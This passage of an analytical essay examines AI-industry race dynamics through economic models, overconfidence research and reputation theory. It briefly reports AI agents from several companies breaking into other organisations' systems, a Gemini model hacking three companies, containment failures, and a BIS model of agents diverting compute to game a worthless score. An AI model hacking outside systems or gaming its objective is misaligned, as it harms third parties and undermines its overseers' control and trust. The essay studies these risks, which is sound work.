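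The loss from the catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. Each side deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which is 20 in this example. Someone who refused to take a losing bet would wait until V reached 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

If one side believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out and becomes a further reason to go first. For a side that puts its own chance of a safe system at 50% and its rival's at 40%, that reason is worth a tenth of D, the harm from a catastrophe. A side that fears disaster more will then hurry more, whether or not it is right about its rival.

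Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting prevents nothing. If both sides waited, safety research could continue and the odds of a safe outcome would improve. Tan accepts that the result applies to a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first.

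AI companies today are somewhere between these cases. They have begun to race, but they release a series of models and can watch what their rivals do after each one. The assumption of a single irreversible deployment doesn't fit this well, though it may fit better near the end of the race.

### Whether companies can slow down without a common rule

In Gan's model, a promise by one company to slow down achieves little. Suppose one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the level that the common rule would set. This removes almost all of its third of the danger, which by itself would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%. Its two rivals still compete with each other, so they cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the probability falls to 57%. The total drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.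 A joint promise would also fail, because each company would gain by secretly speeding up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, rivals slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution, and everybody may end up better off. Gan finds that how rivals respond to a small slowdown by one company depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company has without it, and speed up if it is less. His main scenario is exactly at that boundary, so a modest promise to slow down could be useful or self-defeating if the prize is different from what he assumes.

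Gan's companies also choose their speed only once, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its word. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays level with safety or behind it. If it gets ahead, both companies face a growing chance of a disaster that ends their profits. Each company can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

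Three quantities determine what happens. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of top speed. Fudenberg and Koh compare these with the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- between that level and (1 − g)α, either can last;
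- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

In the low-danger case, the companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma. But the model includes only their profits, and the public might still want them to slow down.

A company's expectations about its rival matter most when the effective hazard is between the two limits. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is a half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If a company with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing to a safe pace is worth 0.3396 times its initial profit and racing is worth 0.3448 times, so it races. If it expects the rival to switch to a safe pace after catching up, slowing is better. The same two companies, facing the same danger, can therefore end up either racing or moving at a safe pace.

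This is the opposite of Tan's result. Here, danger deters companies from racing because each can still reduce it by slowing down, provided its rival responds. The company that is behind races to catch up even under the pacing strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind also led people to make unsafe choices.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company learns about its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, the rival can build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range, pacing can then last only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. Independent checks on unreleased models would therefore help companies keep a promise to slow down, even if nobody could punish a company for breaking it.

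Safety checks reduce the risk of catastrophe less on their own than with a common rule on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 commits six companies to controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan treats such audits as a way to raise safety effort. If every company must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing companies raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4.1%.

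The companies speed up because a month's head start is worth as much as before, but a month's delay now prevents less harm. A driver with better brakes may go faster for the same reason. Gan finds a similar effect if audits make safety research more productive. The companies then lose about a quarter to a third of the benefit by racing faster.

His figure for the 25% requirement probably exaggerates this effect. Spending 25% of compute on safety and 75% on capability research leaves none for serving customers, and no real company could give up all its revenue. Even in the model, the requirement reduces risk by more than 20 percentage points, which would be a very large benefit if the scenario were right.

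Gan finds one alternative to a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and they would all slow to the same pace as under the rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the published findings.

### Safety that sells, and rivals who wait

Most of these models assume that caution reduces a company's speed or power. Critics can answer that safety work often improves the product, as training AI models to follow instructions did. A business will not give its files to an agent that might delete them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that safety investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality, and that fierce competition should lead companies to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident. Similarly, Tsoy finds that competing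 firms invest more in the safety of a shared language model than would maximise their joint profit.

This objection is right about a large part of safety spending, but it does not remove the conflict. A company will pay for all the safety work that earns back its cost, and competition may well push it to do so sooner. Any further precaution makes the company slower or poorer without attracting customers, so the race models still apply to it. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models during training is probably one such precaution, since customers may never notice it.

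Catastrophic risks are more likely than everyday failures to be beyond that point, because customers cannot see a disaster that has not happened and would not bear most of the harm. As evidence of neglect, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are weak evidence, because outsiders rarely know how long a test should have taken, but they are what one would expect if competition preserves the safety work that customers notice and reduces the rest.

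Safety work that improves the product can also speed up the race. If a new training method makes AI systems more obedient and more capable, the company that finds it is safer at its current level of capability but reaches the next level sooner. Whether the total risk falls depends on which effect is larger, and none of these models measures that.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) raise a different objection in *AI Safety and Competition*, which is that competition can make companies wait to release a product. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release a product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Private tests may miss a danger, but a release reveals whether the product is safe. The companies build their products in similar ways, so each can also learn something about its own product from the other's release. A company that releases first keeps the larger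 share of the market if its product proves safe.

If private tests are good and the first mover's advantage is large, the companies race to release. Suppose the tests are perfect, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and a safe product earns 1 while an unsafe one loses 1. If only one company releases early and its product proves safe, it later keeps 90% of the market instead of half. When the chance that the products are unsafe is 52%, an early release loses 0.04 on average, but the head start is worth 0.19. Both companies therefore release early, although they would earn more together if both waited.

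At a 60% chance, the early release loses 0.20 on average and the head start is worth 0.16. Each company now releases early only if it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 70%, both wait. A higher risk does deter these companies, because waiting lets them avoid the loss from an unsafe product.

If private tests are poor and the products are very similar, each company may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result. For example, an AI company that sees a rival's agent delete customers' files can fix its own agent before more people are harmed. This waiting can delay releases beyond the point that would maximize the companies' joint profits. It is an exception to the claim that competition always shortens delay, and it may describe some new products well.

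But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product and that doing so stops the damage. If the first failure is a catastrophe that destroys both companies, the one that waited learns nothing it can use. Waiting for a rival also delays only the release. A company can keep building stronger models in the meantime, and may want to, so that it is ready to release its own product as soon as its rival's proves safe.

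## The case that overconfidence drives ambition and weakens caution

On the overconfidence account, the leaders of AI companies push ahead because they overrate what they can build or, more seriously, how safely they can build it, and they might do so even without a rival. In most race models, by contrast, companies know how dangerous their work is and hurry because of what their rivals might do.

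The strongest version of this argument is that confident people are more likely to end up in charge, even if nobody is foolish. People who thought in 2015 that human-level AI was a fantasy did not found companies to build it, and those who thought it possible but uncontrollable mostly stayed away too. That left people who believed they could build and control it, often more safely than whoever was already ahead. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology, and several OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 for a similar reason. Investors then tend to favour founders who promise a great deal. A leader who loses faith can resign, but the company will probably look for a successor who still believes in the project.

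### How the most optimistic group comes to act

Suppose five groups are each deciding whether to build a powerful AI system, and the true chance that it would cause a disaster is 20%. Each group would accept a risk of up to 10% for the benefits it expects. Working separately, they estimate the risk at 8%, 14%, 21%, 26% and 31%, so only the first group builds. Anybody who studied only that group would find founders who badly underestimated the danger, even though the five estimates average exactly 20%.

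Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. In their model, each of N agents can take an action whose true value to everyone is V. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, the chance that a given agent acts wrongly is

p = 1 − F(−V),

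where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29% with two agents, 50% with four and 82% with ten. The agents in the model care only about the common good and have no bias, so a profit motive or vanity would make the problem worse.

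Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, because whoever most overrates an item tends to win it. A sensible bidder therefore asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else values it less, and bids lower. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who could act alone should reason the same way. If the values of possible actions vary around zero as much as the errors in agents' estimates do, an agent should act only when its estimate is above 0.54 for two agents, or above 1 for four.

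The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse applies only to people who ignore what they could infer from others holding back. In one of its examples, 15 people can each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If the paper is harmful and they all act on their impressions, there is a 99% chance that somebody will publish it. But each person's choice matters only if the other 14 hold back, which is evidence against publishing. If they all allow for this, someone with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, and the chance that a harmful paper is published falls to 43%. A majority vote would lower it to about 2%.

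The post cites evidence that companies bidding in American federal auctions do allow for the winner's curse. These companies can bid repeatedly and learn what their purchases were worth. The founder of an AI company gets much less practice and may never learn how close the company came to disaster.

The curse best explains why someone takes a first step, such as training a system more powerful than any before it. Once several companies have taken that step, another group's decision to join has less effect on whether the technology exists, and competition probably explains that decision better than the curse does. The model also assumes that agents make independent errors. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they probably share some mistakes, which a vote among them would not correct.

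Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour deferring to the group, since mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument. The argument is a good reason not to require consensus for every experiment, but people could recover from most of the mavericks' mistakes, so we can learn little from their record about a mistake that nobody could undo.

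### Evidence from other industries

The best-known research on overconfident chief executives identifies them by how long they hold their stock options, which let them buy their company's shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. A chief executive's salary and career already depend on the company, so a cautious one would normally cash in a profitable option before it expires and invest the money elsewhere. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) studied the heads of Forbes 500 companies and classed those who persistently kept this extra financial exposure to their company as overconfident. The usual test for overconfidence is whether a chief executive ever held an option into its final year when the shares were worth at least 40% more than the option price.

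*Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) reports that about 20% of chief executives met this test in data from 1980 to 1994, and around 40% in later data. The increase may reflect only the spread of stock options, which gave executives more chances to meet the test.

Malmendier and Tate expect overconfident chief executives to invest too much when their companies have plenty of cash, and sometimes too little when they don't. These executives overrate their companies' projects, but they also think the stock market undervalues their companies' shares, so they dislike selling shares to pay for those projects. In data from 1997 to 2012, each extra dollar of cash flow went with about 1.2 cents more investment at companies with overconfident chief executives than at others. The difference was 1.9 cents at companies with weak or no credit ratings, and there was no difference at companies with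 strong ratings.

These effects are small, but mergers provide further evidence. Overconfident chief executives bought more companies than other chief executives did, especially when they had cash available, and share prices reacted worse to their acquisition announcements.

AI developers raise enormous sums from outside investors. This theory predicts restraint only if those investors value the company less than the founder does, which makes the founder reluctant to sell shares. If investors share the founder's optimism and pay a high price, the theory gives the founder no reason to hold back.

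*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compared the options test with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities and found that the test picks out people with traits linked to overconfidence, but also people of lower ability. Some of the poor decisions that researchers attribute to overconfidence may therefore be due to lower ability instead.

Surveys measure overprecision more directly. In a study that Malmendier and Tate describe, researchers asked American finance chiefs every quarter for ten years to forecast stock market returns, with a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time. Financial forecasting was part of their job, so expertise alone seems to protect poorly against overprecision.

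Founders also have to judge their competitors. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested how well people do this. Players decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners, who shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10. In some rounds chance decided the entrants' ranking, and in others their skill at a quiz or puzzle did. More people entered when skill counted, and the difference was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.

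AI founders are in much the same position as those volunteers. Moore and Healy showed that people tend to rank themselves too low on hard tasks. This tendency may keep most people out of the AI industry, but it would have less effect on the few who choose to enter.

Two studies of innovation found benefits from overconfidence. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) found that large American companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents from 1980 to 1994, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect was stronger in competitive industries. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh (2012), using data from 1993 to 2003, found that overconfident chief executives also got more innovation from the same research spending, though only in innovative industries. Malmendier and Tate suggest that such benefits help explain why companies keep appointing overconfident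 people.

The AI industry is competitive and innovative, so these studies support the claim that overconfidence raises ambition. They give much less support to the claim that overconfidence weakens caution, because they measured patents and citations, not harm to people outside the company.

### When a company would choose a manager who misjudges

A company might knowingly prefer a manager who misreads evidence. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, models a company that delegates a decision to a manager with private information and slightly different aims. The two agree on how often each situation arises, but the manager may trust the information too much or too little. Large departures from the company's preferred decision harm it disproportionately more than small ones, so it wants a manager whose departures are about the same size whatever the information is.

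In one of Espitia's examples, the risk manager of a nuclear power plant agrees with the director about protection when the plant is in danger but wants less than the director when it is safe. Suppose the director wants a protection level of 4 when the plant is safe and 10 when it is in danger, while the manager wants 2 and 10. The two conditions are equally likely, and a gauge shows the right one 80% of the time.

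| Gauge reading | What the director would choose | Manager who trusts the gauge 80% | Manager who trusts it 72.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Danger | 8.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

The well-calibrated manager falls short by 1.6 after a safe reading and by 0.4 after a danger reading. The underconfident manager falls short by 1 each time, which gives the director a smaller loss because the loss is the square of the shortfall.

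Espitia finds that overconfidence is useful when a manager is naturally too slow to respond to information. For example, a middle manager may hate giving a weak employee a low reward. If that manager also trusts reports of poor performance too much, the reward will be closer to what the chief executive wants. By the same logic, the board of an AI company might want an overconfident head of product and an underconfident head of safety.

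An underconfident safety chief would keep more protection in place after a clean test, but would also react less to an alarming one, as the table shows. In the model, how good a manager is depends only on what the company wants. If the company gives little weight to harm to outsiders, so will a manager who suits it perfectly. Founders are a different problem, because nobody appointed them after comparing their judgment with other candidates'.

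### Biases that could affect AI developers

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of psychological biases that could lead developers to misjudge a dangerous system. He later published it as a blog post, *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. He chose biases that had held up well when psychologists repeated the original experiments. He was concerned that developers might fail to notice that a system has become too powerful to stop, or might notice this but wrongly believe that the system is safe.

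| Bias | What it means | How it could mislead a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Expecting more personal success than the odds justify | Assuming that staff could stop a system that they could not |
| Scope insensitivity | Responding similarly to harms of very different sizes | Treating a global catastrophe much like an ordinary accident |
| Escalation of commitment | Persisting with a failing plan because of what one has put into it | Continuing to patch an unsafe design when a different one is needed |
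| Mere exposure | Coming to like something because it is familiar | Trusting a system after working with it for months |
| Optimism bias | Thinking oneself less at risk than one's peers | Believing that accidents happen to other companies |

Critch cites extensive psychological research on some of these biases, including a review of 53 experiments on the illusion of control and another of 208 on mere exposure. He also cites research showing that software teams in particular tend to persist with failing projects. Of the evidence he lists, this is the closest to AI development, where a company may have spent billions of dollars on one approach.

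The experiments Critch cites tested other people on other tasks, so his list of biases supports only a suspicion about AI developers. Some of the biases could also work in the opposite direction. Critch notes that scope insensitivity can make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, and engineers who work with a model every day see more of its failures than anyone else. Critch expects the biases to do the most damage where there is no established science for testing whether a system is safe, because developers then have to rely on intuition.

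### Developers' forecasts and their view of the danger

Developers' forecasts about capability are easier to check than their judgments of safety. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with the American public. It surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The public's figure was 44% in a second poll in September.

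Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reported that about a quarter of each group thought it could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, against 38% of the public. Familiarity with AI explains only part of such differences. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly used AI expected it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

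A gap between two groups cannot show which is wrong. Anthropic's staff often try models before release, so they may have good reasons to expect rapid progress. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and Anthropic's value depends on other people sharing that expectation.

Their economic forecasts go further beyond what they see at work. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reported that the median staff member's answers implied American economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public and an actual rate of 2.2% the previous year. This forecast could be wrong even if AI improves as fast as the staff expect, because other companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit.

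The deadlines for some of AI leaders' public forecasts have already passed. Musk suggested in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That was too early by any broad definition of intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which leaves him another year. There is also time left for the forecast Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made in May 2026, that AI would help make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Founder Sees AI Co-Author A Nobel Discovery Within A Year*.

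Other leading figures expected too little of AI. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly answer a question about this example. Musk and LeCun erred in opposite directions, so their mistakes do not suggest that AI leaders always expect too much. Both may have been overconfident, but two memorable failures cannot establish how common overconfidence is among AI leaders.

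The same people can expect rapid progress and still fear its results. Clark told the audience for his forecasts that AI had a non-zero chance of wiping out humanity. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people acts as they intend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people who build AI worry it could severely damage or destroy humanity.

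These statements are strong evidence against the simplest version of the overconfidence argument, in which developers think the technology is safe. They are compatible with a version in which developers think it is dangerous but overrate their ability to manage it relative to others. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. As in Tan's model, founders who believe their own system is safer than a rival's have a reason to hurry, even if they are wrong.

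A company could test that belief by writing down how likely it thinks a safeguard is to hold before outside experts attack it. If it says 90% in each of 50 tests and the safeguard holds in only 30, the company is overconfident. No leading developer is known to publish such a record. The containment failures of 2026 suggest that companies overrated some of their controls, but a single failure cannot prove it, because a safeguard correctly given a 90% chance of holding still fails one time in ten.

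### Whether less confidence would mean more caution

People often call a decision overconfident when they mean only that it is wrong. A company might put off safety work because it doubts that anyone can predict how advanced AI will behave, and so may have too little confidence in the available evidence. Another might expect early AI systems to solve the safety problems of later ones. That could be a serious mistake, but the company's plans might hardly change if everyone there became slightly less sure of everything.

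This objection is right that a general lack of confidence is no substitute for correcting particular mistakes. The best reply is that overprecision has a predictable effect on people who believe a risk is small. Suppose an executive is certain that a new model has a 1.5% chance of causing a disaster. After thinking harder about the uncertainty, she gives that figure only a 50% chance of being right, and gives a 25% chance each to a risk of zero and a risk of 12%. Her central estimate is still 1.5%, but the average risk is now

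0.5 × 1.5% + 0.25 × 0% + 0.25 × 12% = 3.75%.

The average has more than doubled because a small risk could be much higher than she thought but only slightly lower. The same doubt would lower the estimate of someone who began by thinking disaster was almost certain.

Doubt also makes tests more valuable. An executive who is certain that the risk is 1.5% has no reason to pay for a test that could tell a risk of zero from a risk of 12%. An executive who thinks either is possible would pay for the test if a bad result would lead her to delay the model. The test is worth much less to her if she would release the model even at a 12% risk, because a rival is about to release its own.

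## The case that reputation makes safety pay, and the case that it rewards ambition

An executive who knows a model is risky may hold it back, even when a rival is about to release its own, if a careless launch would drive away customers, recruits or investors. Researchers with several job offers can turn down a company they think is reckless, and investors know that a scandal can wipe out years of expected profit. On this view, much safety spending pays for itself, so regulators don't have to require it.

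The opposite view is that a company worried about its reputation may hurry to protect it, because the same customers, recruits and investors can see which company has the strongest model but can rarely see which is the most careful.

### When a good name is worth keeping

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked what stops a company from selling shoddy goods when customers cannot judge quality before they buy and no court will enforce a promise about it. They answered that customers pay a trusted company more than its product costs to make, and leave if it cheats them. A company that cuts corners saves money quickly but risks losing that extra profit.

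Suppose that customers' trust earns a company an extra profit of π each year, and that r is the interest rate. If the extra profit starts next year and never ends, it is worth π/r today. Cutting corners saves G, and outsiders find out with probability q. The company keeps its standard when

q × π / r > G.

Suppose trust is worth $100 million a year to a company and the interest rate is 10%, so the company's reputation is worth $1 billion. Skipping a set of safety tests would save $200 million.

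| Situation | Expected loss from skipping the tests | Does the company run them? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders are certain to find out | $1 billion | Yes |
| They have a 50% chance of finding out | $500 million | Yes |
| They have a 10% chance of finding out | $100 million | No |
| They are certain to find out, but the company's leaders care only about the next two years | $174 million | No |
| They are certain to find out, but each year there is a 40% chance that a rival takes the whole market | $120 million | No |

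The last two rows matter most for AI. A leader who expects one company to win the race within two years has little reason to care about customers in 2035, so reputation would least restrain the people who expect the most powerful systems soonest.

The condition also requires a high enough profit margin. If a price war cut the value of trust from $100 million a year to $15 million, the company's reputation would be worth only $150 million, and it would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught.

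For a company as valuable as Anthropic, the condition looks easy to meet. Investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. If a reputation for care accounted for 1% of that, it would be worth $15 billion. Anthropic spends roughly $200 million a quarter on compute for safety research, so halving that spending would save $400 million a year. A 3% chance each year of losing the $15 billion would be enough to deter the cut, but the reputation is at risk only if outsiders would notice the cut and care about it.

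Public grades make poor safety practices easier to notice. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. But graders cannot mark down a company for what it keeps secret. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May.

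### How safety can raise the price of a model

A company can also profit from safety when its reputation is not at stake. In Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and its business customers, accidents do not harm the provider's reputation, and nobody can sue it. The customers bear the costs. If a travel agency's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers. A safer model reduces this risk, so the agency will pay more for access to it, and the provider gets part of the benefit through its fee.

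For example, suppose ten agencies would each gain $1 million from a safer model, and the improvement would cost the provider $6 million. If the provider can bargain for 70% of each agency's gain, it collects $7 million and makes the improvement. If it can get only half, it would collect $5 million, so it does not make the improvement, even though the agencies would gain $10 million in total. The agencies would be better off if they all paid a little more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

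The type of fee also affects investment in safety. Charging per token leads customers to use the model less, so the provider captures less of the gain. Tsoy finds that a provider earns more from subscriptions and invests more in safety when it sells them.

Competition among the customers can either raise or lower their investment in safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), lower costs at one firm raise its own profit by 2.3 times as much as they raise the whole industry's. More than half of its gain is profit its rivals lose, so each firm invests more in safety than would be best for them as a group. But competition also reduces each firm's sales and profits, so each firm gains less from an improvement in safety, and stronger competition can lower the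 total invested.

This explains well why AI companies work hard to prevent embarrassing answers and broken code. But a travel agency wouldn't pay a higher fee to protect other people from a weapon that a model helped a terrorist make.

### Why managers may fear looking slow

In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), the economist Bengt Holmström modelled a manager whose ability nobody knows for certain. Employers judge it from results, which also depend on effort and luck. The manager therefore works hard to look able, even without a bonus. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it, so it doesn't mislead them. But a manager who worked less hard than expected would look less able than they really are.

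Managers gain more from effort when luck affects their results less. If ability and luck account equally for the variation in results, an extra point of performance raises employers' estimate of ability by half a point. If luck accounts for nine times as much of the variation as ability, the same extra point raises the estimate by only a tenth of a point.

Holmström's manager has one task, but an AI executive must divide resources between capability and safety. A new model's test scores are a much clearer signal than a year without a serious accident, which might reflect great care or good luck. If the two cases above represent capability and safety, an hour spent on capability improves the executive's reputation five times as much as an hour spent on safety, even if both hours are equally productive.

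David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers may also copy each other to appear able. Able managers tend to agree because they have all noticed something real, while poor managers make different mistakes, so observers treat agreement as a sign of ability.

Suppose that half of all managers are able. The able ones all receive the same information, which is right 80% of the time, and the others guess at random. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to race or wait. If observers assume that both acted on their own information, they will judge the second manager as follows once they know which decision was right:

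| Second manager's decision | Chance of being able, if both chose the same | Chance of being able, if they chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

The second manager looks better by copying the first, whatever happens. A manager with private doubts about racing will therefore race if the first one did, and nobody will learn about the doubts. Observers may eventually realise that managers copy each other and give less credit for agreement, but Scharfstein and Stein show that copying can continue because being wrong alone still looks very bad.

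An AI executive who races with rivals and helps cause an accident can say that the whole industry made the same judgment, but one who pauses alone and turns out to be wrong has no such excuse for losing ground. This may help explain why Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, a trend that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised. But defence contracts also pay well, so each company could have changed its policy without considering what the others were doing.

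Copying can spread caution too. If two or three leading companies paused, an executive who carried on would risk being wrong alone. Scharfstein and Stein's theory therefore predicts that companies will act alike, but not whether they will all be fast or all be careful.

### Harm that reputation cannot prevent

Reputation encourages safety only if people can connect a harm to the company that caused it. In September 2026, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce said their tactics resembled those of agents it had previously linked to OpenAI but did not confidently blame the company, KTVU reported. If specialists cannot identify the source of an attack, customers are unlikely to be able to. In the Klein and Leffler condition, q is then close to zero, and even a very valuable reputation gives a company little reason to be careful.

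Sometimes people blame the whole industry. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A customer who read all four reports might conclude that AI agents are dangerous, rather than that any one company is careless. If an accident costs five companies $10 billion in lost business, shared equally, the company that caused it loses $2 billion and the other four lose $8 billion between them, however careful they were.

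Shared blame does give companies a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere would have threatened them all. They needed a joint organisation, though, because no operator could have protected the industry's reputation just by protecting its own.

Concern for its reputation gives a company no extra reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the whole industry, because there would be no market left in which to lose customers. Such a disaster would ruin the careful companies along with the one that caused it. Fear for its own survival may still make a company somewhat careful.

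*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes a similar weakness in prices. It studies AI agents inside ordinary firms, not the reputation of AI companies. The firms own computing capacity and let agents run it. An agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent may divert capacity from useful work to raise that score.

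Market prices limit this diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees to work alongside them, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to return to it.

But diversion also raises the chance of a common loss, which would destroy part of every firm's income. If the loss has a 10% chance and would leave 20% of income intact, a firm can expect to keep 92% of its income. If the chance is 50%, it can expect to keep only 60%. Useful work then contributes less to the agent's objective, while the worthless score counts as much as before, so the agent diverts more capacity and the loss becomes more likely still. The economy can end up with either a little diversion or a lot.

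Investors in the model account for the common loss when valuing AI capacity, but each treats its probability as fixed, because one investor's money barely changes it. They can therefore build too much capacity in the single-industry version, where people would be better off if all investors cut back slightly. With two industries the result can reverse, because more AI in one can raise the value of useful work in the other. Spending more on checking the agents may not help on its own, because if every firm does it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Moving money from new capacity into checking can still leave people better off.

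Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied little diversion and only one possible outcome. This is weak evidence that the problem is small. The argument about investors is more useful because it also applies to people who buy shares in AI companies. They will pay less for a company whose accidents would hurt only that company, but no shareholder gains much by paying for restraint that lowers a risk to the whole economy.

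### Anthropic's reputation in 2026

Anthropic is the best test of these ideas because no rival has built so much of its public image on safety. Its leaders have long argued that this image helps it hire, and that rivals must then take more care to attract the same people. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics agree that its image attracts staff. One argues that Anthropic wants to keep its employees, so it is under strong pressure to appear to share their values. The argument appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Employees are also harder to fool than customers because they can see more of what the company does. But researchers also want compute and strong models, as Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI showed. Someone who joined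 Anthropic in 2026 got a mission, some of the world's best models and shares in a fast-growing company, so we can't tell from its success at hiring how much the mission mattered.

In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic presented safety as both an asset and a liability. It warned that its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage the risks of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that people might object to its political and social positions, or to its not taking one. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported a further warning that US government action could damage the company's reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors. Companies that go public usually list every risk their lawyers can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's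 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so these warnings are poor evidence of how likely each problem is.

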